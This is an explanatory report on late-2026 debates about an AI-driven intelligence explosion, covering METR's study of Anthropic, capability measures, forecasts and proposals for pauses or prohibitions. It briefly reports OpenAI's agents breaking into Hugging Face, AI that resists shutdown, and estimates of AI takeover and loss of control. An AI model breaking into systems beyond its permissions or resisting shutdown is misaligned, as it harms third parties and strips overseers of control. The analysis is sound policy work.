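They also expect "growth spurts" if AI is good at improving only some parts of the process. For example, if the code that runs calculations on a chip is 50 per cent efficient, even a brilliant programmer can only double its efficiency. Further progress must then come from improving other parts.

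### Thorstad's five doubts

Thorstad accepts that AI may improve quickly for a while. He gives five reasons to doubt that its improvement would keep accelerating until machines were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

Thorstad first argues that such growth would be extraordinary and so needs extraordinary evidence, and he finds that Chalmers offers very little. Chalmers pointed out that a relatively small advantage in ability let Turing design a computer, when an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when the easiest discoveries had not yet been made. He is right that it is weak evidence about what happens after many rounds of improvement. The estimates of *r* are better evidence, though hardly extraordinary.

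Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find, whoever is looking for them. American regulators approved over forty new drugs for every billion dollars spent on research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. His other example is Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, chip research became eighteen times less productive, and the industry kept up the pace only by spending far more on research.

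But *r* already accounts for diminishing returns, and the chip example supports the other side. Chip capacity doubled about 21 times in those years, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings, which gives an *r* of about 5. If chips could have researched and built better chips themselves, these returns would have been more than enough for an explosion. The figure counts money as well as labour, so it is not directly comparable with the estimates for software, but it shows that ideas can become much harder to find without *r* falling below 1.

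Bottlenecks are a stronger objection. If developers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit and the remaining tenth not at all, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. This would rule out the kind of growth Thorstad disputes, but still allow ten years of AI progress in one year, which is an intelligence explosion in the more modest sense that Chan and colleagues use.

His next reason is that growth runs into physical limits. Transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, and chips overheat if engineers push too much energy through them. Nobody disputes that such limits exist, and Chan and colleagues accept that they must eventually bring *r* below 1. People disagree about how far away the limits are. Limits on transistors also matter less to a loop that improves the software on existing chips.

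Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing have brought only linear gains. If intelligence had kept pace with the number of transistors on a chip, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which is hard to believe. This is a good argument against careless talk of multiplying intelligence, but whether gains count as linear depends on the scale. In chess, a fixed gain in rating points multiplies the odds of winning, so a linear rise in rating means an exponential rise in those odds. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this problem because their condition depends only on how much more research a better system gets done, whichever scale is used for ability.

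### What the companies' figures show

*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, summarises a more practical case for doubt that the writer Ramez Naam made in September 2026. Naam read OpenAI's own data as showing that AI could automate only short pieces of the research process. He expected each gain in ability to add less speed than the last, and further acceleration to require exponentially more computing power and money. He also saw no sign that AI progress had accelerated. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas added that each unit of progress has been costing more, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

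The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees. He thinks AI research resembles mathematics because both reward persistence and have plenty of easy discoveries left, and in mathematics AI went from failing at addition to solving famous problems within a few years. The comparison may hold for making code run faster, but testing other ideas in AI research can require a three-month training run, which checking a proof does not.

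According to Anthropic figures reported by Chan and colleagues, the share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led the work, so the ratings were not independent. The figures also don't measure how much AI contributed to progress, since a thousand routine tasks may contribute less than one good decision about what to try next.

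Other test results are mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic compared its models' research choices with those of human researchers, and that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference. But GPT-6, one of the strongest models, fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

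Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the industry, accepts that the progress in coding is real but thinks Anthropic concludes too much from it. In *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, he argued that the company had shown only faster coding, entirely under human control, and that AGI would require new ideas. That was a fair description of the evidence in June, but it does not address the possibility that faster coding might help someone find those ideas.

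### An outside look at Anthropic

Until late 2026, almost all the evidence about how much AI speeds up AI research came from AI companies or their employees. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report. The sample was small, the questions were crude, and earlier research by METR had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. METR also thought the company had overlooked the possibility that research would speed up greatly well before AI could do all of it.

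METR then looked much more closely. From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave it data on training, computing power and the results of unreleased models, and let it interview staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR published its findings on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That amounts to about two years of progress in one. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR put the true figure between 1.3 and 3.

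METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of it. If so, AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier one. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Even if the answers were accurate, the company would not progress 12 times as fast just because each person finished their own tasks 12 times as fast, since other parts of the work could still hold it back.

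The result undermines Naam's claim, made before METR published, that nothing had accelerated. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that people who looked only at released models could still argue that the pace had barely changed. The scores of unreleased models made that argument hard to defend. The finding also surprised some METR staff, who had not expected a substantial acceleration.

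There are several reasons for caution. Infobae reports that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check. It also reports that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. METR saw nothing that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this, having changed its mind several times during the study. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. The company's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that this evidence was commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster, in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement. METR accepts no payment for its work, according to KSL's *Anthropic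 rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

The pace could also double with an *r* below 1. A good new tool makes its users faster once, and they may then keep that speed or gradually slow down as the problems get harder. An explosion requires each speed-up to cause another. Anthropic's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant, and according to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. The report is strong evidence that AI now speeds up AI research, but much weaker evidence that each speed-up causes another.

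### Better at AI research, or at everything?

An AI system could become extremely good at improving AI software without becoming much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that speed up AI research from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow abilities have to improve for AI to keep speeding up its own progress. The researchers consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term, mainly in work that a computer can check quickly, such as programming and mathematics.

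*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) also challenges the assumption that general superintelligence would arrive soon after AI research is automated. Reed observes that the industry once pursued general intelligence but now concentrates on coding and AI research. However, Cunningham and colleagues mention that a narrow system trying to raise its test scores might find a method that lets AI learn any new task from very few examples. Such a method would quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress.

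Experts disagree about this, partly along institutional lines. In August and September 2025, 25 leading researchers from several universities and from companies such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic gave interviews on the subject. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They generally expected AI to develop gradually from an assistant into an autonomous developer, but disagreed about what would happen next. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers, who may know more about the latest systems or have more reason to believe in them. Seventeen of those interviewed expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems best at AI research for their own use, so the public might not see an acceleration until well after it had begun.

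### The September 2026 paper and its proposals

Chan and colleagues make a more cautious claim than Good did. They argue that AI is on track to automate most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years, and that this could set off an intelligence explosion through software alone. They think the productivity gains have not yet reached the necessary threshold, but that those from newer systems are probably approaching it. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports that they wrote in a personal capacity. Davidson, Eth and Anton Korinek, who wrote some of the main models, also co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent check on the research above.

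Chan and colleagues expect the first effect of full automation to be a sudden increase in the number of researchers. OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and AI systems have used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to a working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, they estimate between 2 million and 200 million. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would cost no more to run than today's systems, which may well be wrong at first.

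They fear that abilities might then grow faster than society could adapt, that people might lose control of AI systems, and that whoever had the best systems might escape the usual checks on power. They also list reasons why the effects might be milder. AI could become superhuman in a few fields long before it became generally superhuman. Even a generally superhuman system would have to wait for experiments, materials and permits. AI might also speed up safety research.

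One of the three priorities they propose for policymakers is to find out what is happening inside the companies. Governments could require developers to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms are improving, and how they divide their spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. The spending figures would help outsiders estimate *r* properly. Independent inspectors could also work inside the companies, as they do in American nuclear regulation.

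Another priority is to develop ways to steer and constrain an explosion. Governments could make further development depend on adequate safety measures, limit how fast AI abilities increase, and prepare to pause particular research jobs in data centres. They could also support useful work that existing incentives fail to reward, such as using AI to find treatments for neglected diseases, and agree with other countries to share information about incidents. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such powers could delay benefits, and that a badly designed rule could let a government slow down every company except its favourite.

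Chan and colleagues' remaining priority is to prepare society in case an explosion happens anyway. They suggest emergency plans for mass unemployment or loss of control, better defences against engineered diseases, and safeguards to keep governments' use of AI within the law. Many of these would take years to set up, so they want work to start before anyone knows whether an explosion is coming.

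## How close it is, and how far forecasts can be trusted

Faster AI research matters more if AI is already close to human ability. In late 2026, AI systems can do a few things that no person had managed, but they fail at some tasks that most people do every week. Estimates of how close AI is to human ability therefore depend heavily on what people choose to measure.

### Tasks that take a person a week

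METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of the tasks a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need only a few minutes.

METR had found that this horizon was doubling about every four months. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the chart using much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. If that continued, the horizon would grow from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour working year in about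 20 months.

METR acknowledges in the title of its update that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". Measuring longer horizons requires longer tasks, and for the tasks it added, METR relies on estimates of how long people would take. It bases task times on a generally skilled programmer, but a specialist can be up to ten times as fast, so a task rated at a week might take a specialist half a day.

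It is also unclear how long a time horizon AI would need to take over all of a company's coding, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*) had used time horizons to forecast when this would happen, but this uncertainty led them to look for other methods.

### The same systems at the office

Ramez Naam, the writer who doubted that AI progress was accelerating, thinks these charts badly overstate what AI can do in practice. Benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and real work is messier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he reports that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of up to about nine minutes in Google's internal data and 16 minutes in OpenAI's. Estimates based on METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He also finds that the OpenAI figure grew much more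 slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

The gap in level is convincing, but the claim about speed is less so. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in October its agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Doubling the length of a task lowered the success rate by about 10 percentage points, while seven months of progress raised it by about 22. Seven months of progress was therefore worth roughly two doublings in task length, which is close to METR's pace.

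This rough calculation can be reconciled with Naam's, because agents may be getting much better at sometimes finishing long tasks while becoming only slightly more dependable on short ones. An agent that succeeds half the time is very useful to a researcher who can check the result and try again, but not to a payroll department.

### What AI still does badly

Part of METR's update tested judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of programming problems because a computer can check immediately whether each answer works. They have no such automatic check for a choice of research direction, which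 may take months to prove right or wrong.

OpenAI's figures are just as uneven. Its agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35 per cent at launching them and 25 per cent at writing the code that serves models to users. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, the agents also struggle to plan experiments, and work that looks finished may contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

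AI agents also struggle with everyday errands. ShellBench, a test that several research groups built from more than 10 million real interactions, gives agents personal tasks involving emails, calendars, receipts and sometimes phishing attempts. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that leading agents failed more than a third of their attempts. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but it succeeded on all three attempts in fewer than half of the tasks. In one task, agents failed to allow for picking up a child from school in 79.5 per cent of cases.

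Results also depend on the software around the model, which controls the data and tools it can use. One of Meta's models scored 56 per cent with one such set-up and 38 per cent with another. A low score may therefore reflect a poor set-up that somebody could fix in weeks.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The most striking result was in mathematics. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with an internal version of Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Generations of leading mathematicians had tried and failed to prove it.

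Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Lean cannot check whether the original problem is stated correctly, so experts have to. They did so quickly, and on 21 November the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, two organisations behind Lean and its mathematics library, jointly certified both the statement and the proof of the classical hypothesis, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge also claims to have proved a more general version.

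By early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award him its $1 million prize for a solution. Its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. The Fields medallist James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. Another mathematician, Alex Kontorovich, said that he did not understand it yet either, but that a computer is far pickier than he is, according to an Associated Press story carried by HeadTopics, *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*.

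The proof is very probably correct, but it is weaker evidence about AI's abilities in general. Alpöge says he steered the work towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. Every step was also of a kind that a computer could check.

### Wang's argument

Two days after the announcement, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, drew a much broader conclusion in an essay on X. He argued that AI is now intelligent enough to greatly surpass people in every field, and that it lacks only "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". By plumbing he seems to mean connecting a model to the tools, data and permissions it needs.

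*Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) explains why Wang expects models to automate AI research and most other research. In December 2024, models began to solve the hardest problems in the AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. Those problems demand more intellectual ability than most engineers or managers need from day to day, yet the models could not do the engineers' jobs. Wang concludes that they lacked knowledge, context and practical skill rather than intelligence. Developers spent the next two years filling those gaps, and AI became good at coding and cybersecurity. Wang also argues that AI research is much easier than the Riemann hypothesis, which may be the most demanding problem people have ever devised.

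This argument assumes that a machine that can solve a harder problem can also solve an easier one. But Wang ranks problems by how hard they are for people, and the same problems are not always hard for machines. Most people would find it far easier to design a useful test of AI than to prove the Riemann hypothesis, yet METR's staff rejected every test the models designed. Wang could answer that METR tested public models while Alpöge used an internal one. That would be a good answer if internal models have better judgement, but outsiders cannot check whether they do.

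The gaps would also have to be of the kinds Wang names. The forgotten school run is a difficult case for him. Remembering the child took no great intelligence, as he would expect, but a lack of know-how or tools does not obviously explain the failure either. It is unclear whether more training would fix the agents' failure to act on something that mattered, or whether the models lack something.

Even if Wang is right about the gaps, they may not close quickly, because some experiments cannot be sped up and much practical know-how has never been written down. Wang warned that people would struggle to keep control of systems that improve themselves without limits, and he called it "lazy" to treat superintelligence as inevitable, as TheWrap reports.

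### Ability, adoption and effect

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor would say that what Wang calls plumbing is most of the work. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between advances in AI methods, the building of useful products, and the much slower process of people and organisations adopting those products and changing how they work. They compare AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they redesigned the whole factory around electric power, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects on the economy to take decades too, especially where mistakes are dangerous and the law requires caution.

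On this view, someone can accept every test result above and still expect ordinary life to change slowly. Kapoor welcomed METR's more open-ended tests in November and was not surprised that models did badly on them. But adoption can be extremely fast among the people who build the technology. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, 62 per cent more than in September.

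The essay is therefore more persuasive about hospitals and law firms than about the companies developing AI, which don't need to wait for customers to reorganise. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, adds that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that people would have very little chance of controlling. If so, slow adoption would delay most of the benefits but not necessarily the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a capable system would gain power so easily, because people decide what it may do.

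### Forecasts of different things

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published the most discussed forecast of the autumn. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. The term roughly means AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

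They reached these dates in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try, gave the summer or early autumn of 2027. Extending staff reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. They also ran their older model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI had already made progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. The median date in those futures was February 2027. These methods are not fully independent, because several of them depend on METR's study of Anthropic, which the forecasters call their biggest single source. METR had "significant uncertainty" about how to interpret much of the evidence.

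In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that, in lectures in Toronto the same month, he saw a high risk of takeover within three years and "material risk" within six to 18 months. These statements are compatible, but a headline that used only one would give a very different impression.

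The economics-minded AI researcher Ege Erdil is more sceptical. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gave about a 20 per cent chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put it above 50 per cent. They were forecasting the same thing, so they do disagree, though less than their reputations suggest.

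| Forecaster | What would have to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers better than the best human team | Probably in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35 to 65 per cent before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Christiano | Superintelligence | About one in three within a year, if nobody slows down |
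| Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20 per cent before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | As likely as not by 2040 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | As likely as not by 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | As likely as not by 2116 |

The last two rows show how much the wording matters. AI Impacts, a research group, asked both questions in a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, and the combined answers were 69 years apart. An occupation is little more than a collection of tasks, so the dates should have been close. This gap is far larger than the one between Erdil and Kokotajlo, and it suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

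Definitions also differ on whether they include physical work. One of the best-known questions about general AI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, requires a system that can assemble a complicated model car from written instructions. An AI system could automate a company's entire research department without meeting that condition.

Some of these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Christiano's one-in-three estimate assumes the current course continues, so a successful agreement to slow down would not prove him wrong. Forecasts of this kind are useful for judging whether such an agreement is needed, but an investor wants a forecast that accounts for the chance of an agreement.

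### The forecasters' record

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates a long way in both directions. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described an intelligence explosion in 2027. That December, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By February 2026, the group estimated that events were moving at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace.

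Forecasters then moved their dates earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that in April, Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace all of a company's software engineers went from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group hardly changed its forecasts. In November, after METR's report, Eli Lifland moved his median for the superhuman researcher from about 2030 to 2027.

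That report showed how wrong the August forecasts had been. Even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4 per cent chance to an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one METR's figures imply. Events that unlikely do sometimes happen, but the miss is also a good reason to distrust the model. The February 2027 prediction comes from the same model, adjusted to fit the surprise, so it calls for some caution. The forecasters say they published quickly and may have made errors, though they doubt these would change the main conclusions.

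Other forecasters have also been too cautious. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, specialists gave AI an 8.6 per cent chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records on other subjects, gave it 2.3 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

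AI companies have an interest in making bold predictions. In one of the boldest, Anthropic told the American government in March 2025 that it expected AI to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives reasons to doubt this. The Riemann proof may meet that standard in mathematics, but little in METR's or OpenAI's results suggests that AI will meet it in most other fields in the few months left.

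Forecasters have often underestimated how soon AI would pass particular tests, especially in mathematics, and have more often overestimated how soon this would make AI a dependable substitute for skilled people. METR's report may mean that AI's dependability has started to catch up. Nobody has a record good enough to justify confidence about a particular year. A chance of superintelligence by the end of 2027 that is well above zero and well below certainty fits the evidence best. Mowshowitz, who holds a similar view, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent.

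### Too early, or too late

People use both long and short timelines to argue against collective decisions. Some think it is too early to decide. If AI cannot yet plan around a school run, superintelligence may seem like something nobody understands well enough to make decisions about. Patel heads his account of the debate between Erdil and Kokotajlo with a political version of this objection: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake."

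The objection depends on clearer signs coming while there is still time to act on them. That is likely if AI improves gradually and in public, but much less likely if the strongest systems stay inside the companies, as they did during most of the acceleration METR measured. The objection also depends on the assumption that a system that is clumsy at everyday tasks lacks dangerous abilities. Christiano points out that AI systems have already carried out complex cyberattacks, so a system that manages a calendar badly could still do serious harm.

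Others think it is too late for a collective decision, because superintelligence may be a year away and treaties take many years to negotiate. Their argument requires the shortest forecasts to be right, but even Christiano's one-in-three estimate leaves a two-in-three chance of having more than a year. It also assumes that only a full treaty would be useful, when a few companies could agree to slow down much sooner than governments could ratify one.

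Most people with the shortest timelines do not draw this conclusion. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models from theft, because he expects slowing down to have greater drawbacks once an intelligence explosion begins. Erdil, whose median estimate for full automation is 13 years later than Kokotajlo's date for superintelligence, agreed with Kokotajlo that society needs a plan in either case.

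## What a deliberate collective decision is, and who would make it

A group makes a collective decision when it chooses by a procedure whose result its members expect one another to follow. Many people have written plans for superintelligence without authority to speak for anyone else. It is not obvious how a whole society could have such a plan.

### Five conditions

A decision about superintelligence would be deliberate as well as collective if it met five conditions that an outsider could check:

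- The group has a procedure. Everyone can tell who belongs to it and how it settles a question, for example by a vote in parliament or by ratifying a treaty.
- It has real alternatives, meaning at least two options that it could actually carry out.
- Its members weigh reasons for and against the options before they choose.
- The outcome binds the people who could build the technology, or most of them follow it anyway.
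- The group chooses before events settle the matter.

Suppose the boat owners of a fishing village each catch as much as they can until the fish are gone. Nobody chose that outcome; it came about by drift. An owner who stays in port shows restraint, but the others will probably catch his share. A letter from half the village asking for a limit is a petition, and a biologist's prediction that the fish will run out next year is a forecast. The village decides only when the owners meet, compare a limit with the alternatives and keep to what they chose, and they have to do this before the fish are gone.

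This definition does not favour caution. If the owners heard the biologist out and voted to keep fishing, they would have made a collective decision. So would a parliament that debated superintelligence and voted to let companies build it, whether or not the vote was wise. Some of the conditions can be partly met. A treaty that nine of the ten leading developers obeyed would come close to binding everyone, unless the tenth was the furthest ahead.

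People can easily mistake an expectation that superhuman AI will be built for a decision to build it. In the survey behind Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 64 per cent of American adults opposed building it under current conditions, but 67 per cent expected somebody to develop it. People who treat that expectation as final give up on the alternatives without trying them. The political theorist Elke Schwarz, quoted in Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*, thought in 2023 that power was already too concentrated for people even to suggest collectively that nobody should pursue AGI. Politicians in two countries have since made almost that suggestion, but neither country has shown that it could carry it out.

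### The options

A group deciding about superintelligence would have roughly five options:

| Option | What the group chooses | When the limit ends |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | Developers set their own speed | There is no limit |
| Pace | Abilities may grow, but only at a limited speed | When the group changes the speed |
| License | Developers need an authority's approval for each powerful system | For each system, on approval |
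| Conditional commitment | The group will take a stated measure if a stated sign appears | The limit starts only if the sign appears |
| Prohibit until conditions are met | Nobody may develop the technology | When the technology passes the stated tests |

Licensing can resemble this type of prohibition, since both allow development after a test. But a licence depends on one developer's system, while the prohibition applies to every developer until its conditions are met.

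Groups can also combine options or make a ban permanent. The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026 does both. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, it would permanently ban AI that surpasses human cognition and resists attempts to shut it down, and halt other advanced AI until a new federal regulator had set rules. The same month, a parliamentary committee on human rights in Britain recommended a new AI law. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* (2026), the committee wants the law to prohibit developing AGI and superintelligence, among other things, with the details to be decided after a public consultation.

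### Two open letters

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 33,700 people signed it, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. The letter offered a clear alternative, but its signatories had no procedure for deciding whether to adopt it, and the companies that would have had to stop had not agreed to follow such a decision. Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, regrets having welcomed the letter, because opponents have used it ever since to mock anyone who worries about future AI. He much preferred a one-sentence statement from May 2023, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That statement proposed no measure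 for anyone to decide on.

The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 is more specific. It calls for nobody to develop superintelligence until most scientists agree that the work will be safe and under control, and until the idea has "strong public buy-in". By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute had counted 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 that the campaign group Ekō had collected. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists signatories as different as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice.

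Such a list shows that the idea appeals to very different people, but not how many people share it. The signatories also don't all describe it in the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell denied that it was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", and called it a demand for adequate safety measures. The statement's introduction refers to AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but Hardin's announcement uses "most". A parliament that wanted to enact the statement would have to choose between these definitions, because a system could outperform humans on most tasks years before it did so on essentially all of them.

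The policy analyst Dean Ball called the statement silly and counterproductive. As Mowshowitz understands him, Ball thinks stopping everybody would require a global body with almost unchecked power, which few people would agree to. Ball also could not see how existing research could continue if safety had to be established beforehand. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that people can first show one another that they share a goal, then work out a plan. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, argued that campaigners were right to demand a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that limits on child labour are far easier to enforce.

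Ball has a good objection to treating the statement as a policy, but the statement is a petition, and a petition can put prohibition on the agenda without a plan. Even so, no group could properly weigh prohibition against the other options until somebody had described how it would work and what its drawbacks would be.

### Promises and pauses by one company

A company can meet most of the conditions for itself. Its board can compare alternatives, weigh reasons and give orders that the staff will follow, but its decision doesn't bind anyone outside the company.

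Anthropic once made a conditional commitment of this kind, pledging to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company was free to drop the old pledge when it no longer wanted to keep it, and whether it would pause now depends partly on what its rivals do.

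In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week halt to part of the training of its latest models, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. This was a month after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models*. These pauses were real restraints on a leading developer, but they followed incidents, and OpenAI alone would judge when to end them.

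### Who "we" are

In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 17 Nobel laureates, signed a statement called "We Must Act Now". Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale who works on citizens' assemblies, complains in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that technology leaders also keep saying "we" must decide AI's future. This "we" could mean the companies, the United States and China, all states, or the public.

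The AI companies could act soonest. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) recounts that when Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress in September, OpenAI's chief executive agreed within hours. But hardly anyone outside these companies has authorised them to decide. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) describes an interview with Tao Lin, a researcher on Anthropic's safeguards team, who expects AI to make nearly everyone permanently unemployable. Lin said that people should be angry with him and other developers, but that he lives in a bubble and won't meet them. Many others in the industry don't want the companies to decide alone, and more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have asked the American government to support an international slowdown.

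According to Landemore and Tang, the American and Chinese governments are best able to shape the race, though each fears that holding back would give the other an advantage. An agreement between the two could bind most of the leading developers, but everyone else would have to live with a decision they had no part in. An agreement among all states would have a better claim to represent humanity, but it would take longer, and any government that disliked it could refuse to join.

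Landemore and Tang want a citizens' assembly to set the pace. It would reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of companies and governments. Its members would have a stronger claim to represent the public than a company's board does, but they would need governments or companies to enforce the pace they chose.

The people who decide, the people who must obey and the people who live with the consequences can be three different groups. A single country can license the systems that companies sell there, but a prohibition on superintelligence has to apply to everyone able to build it, wherever they are. A vote in one country could therefore start a prohibition but not complete one.

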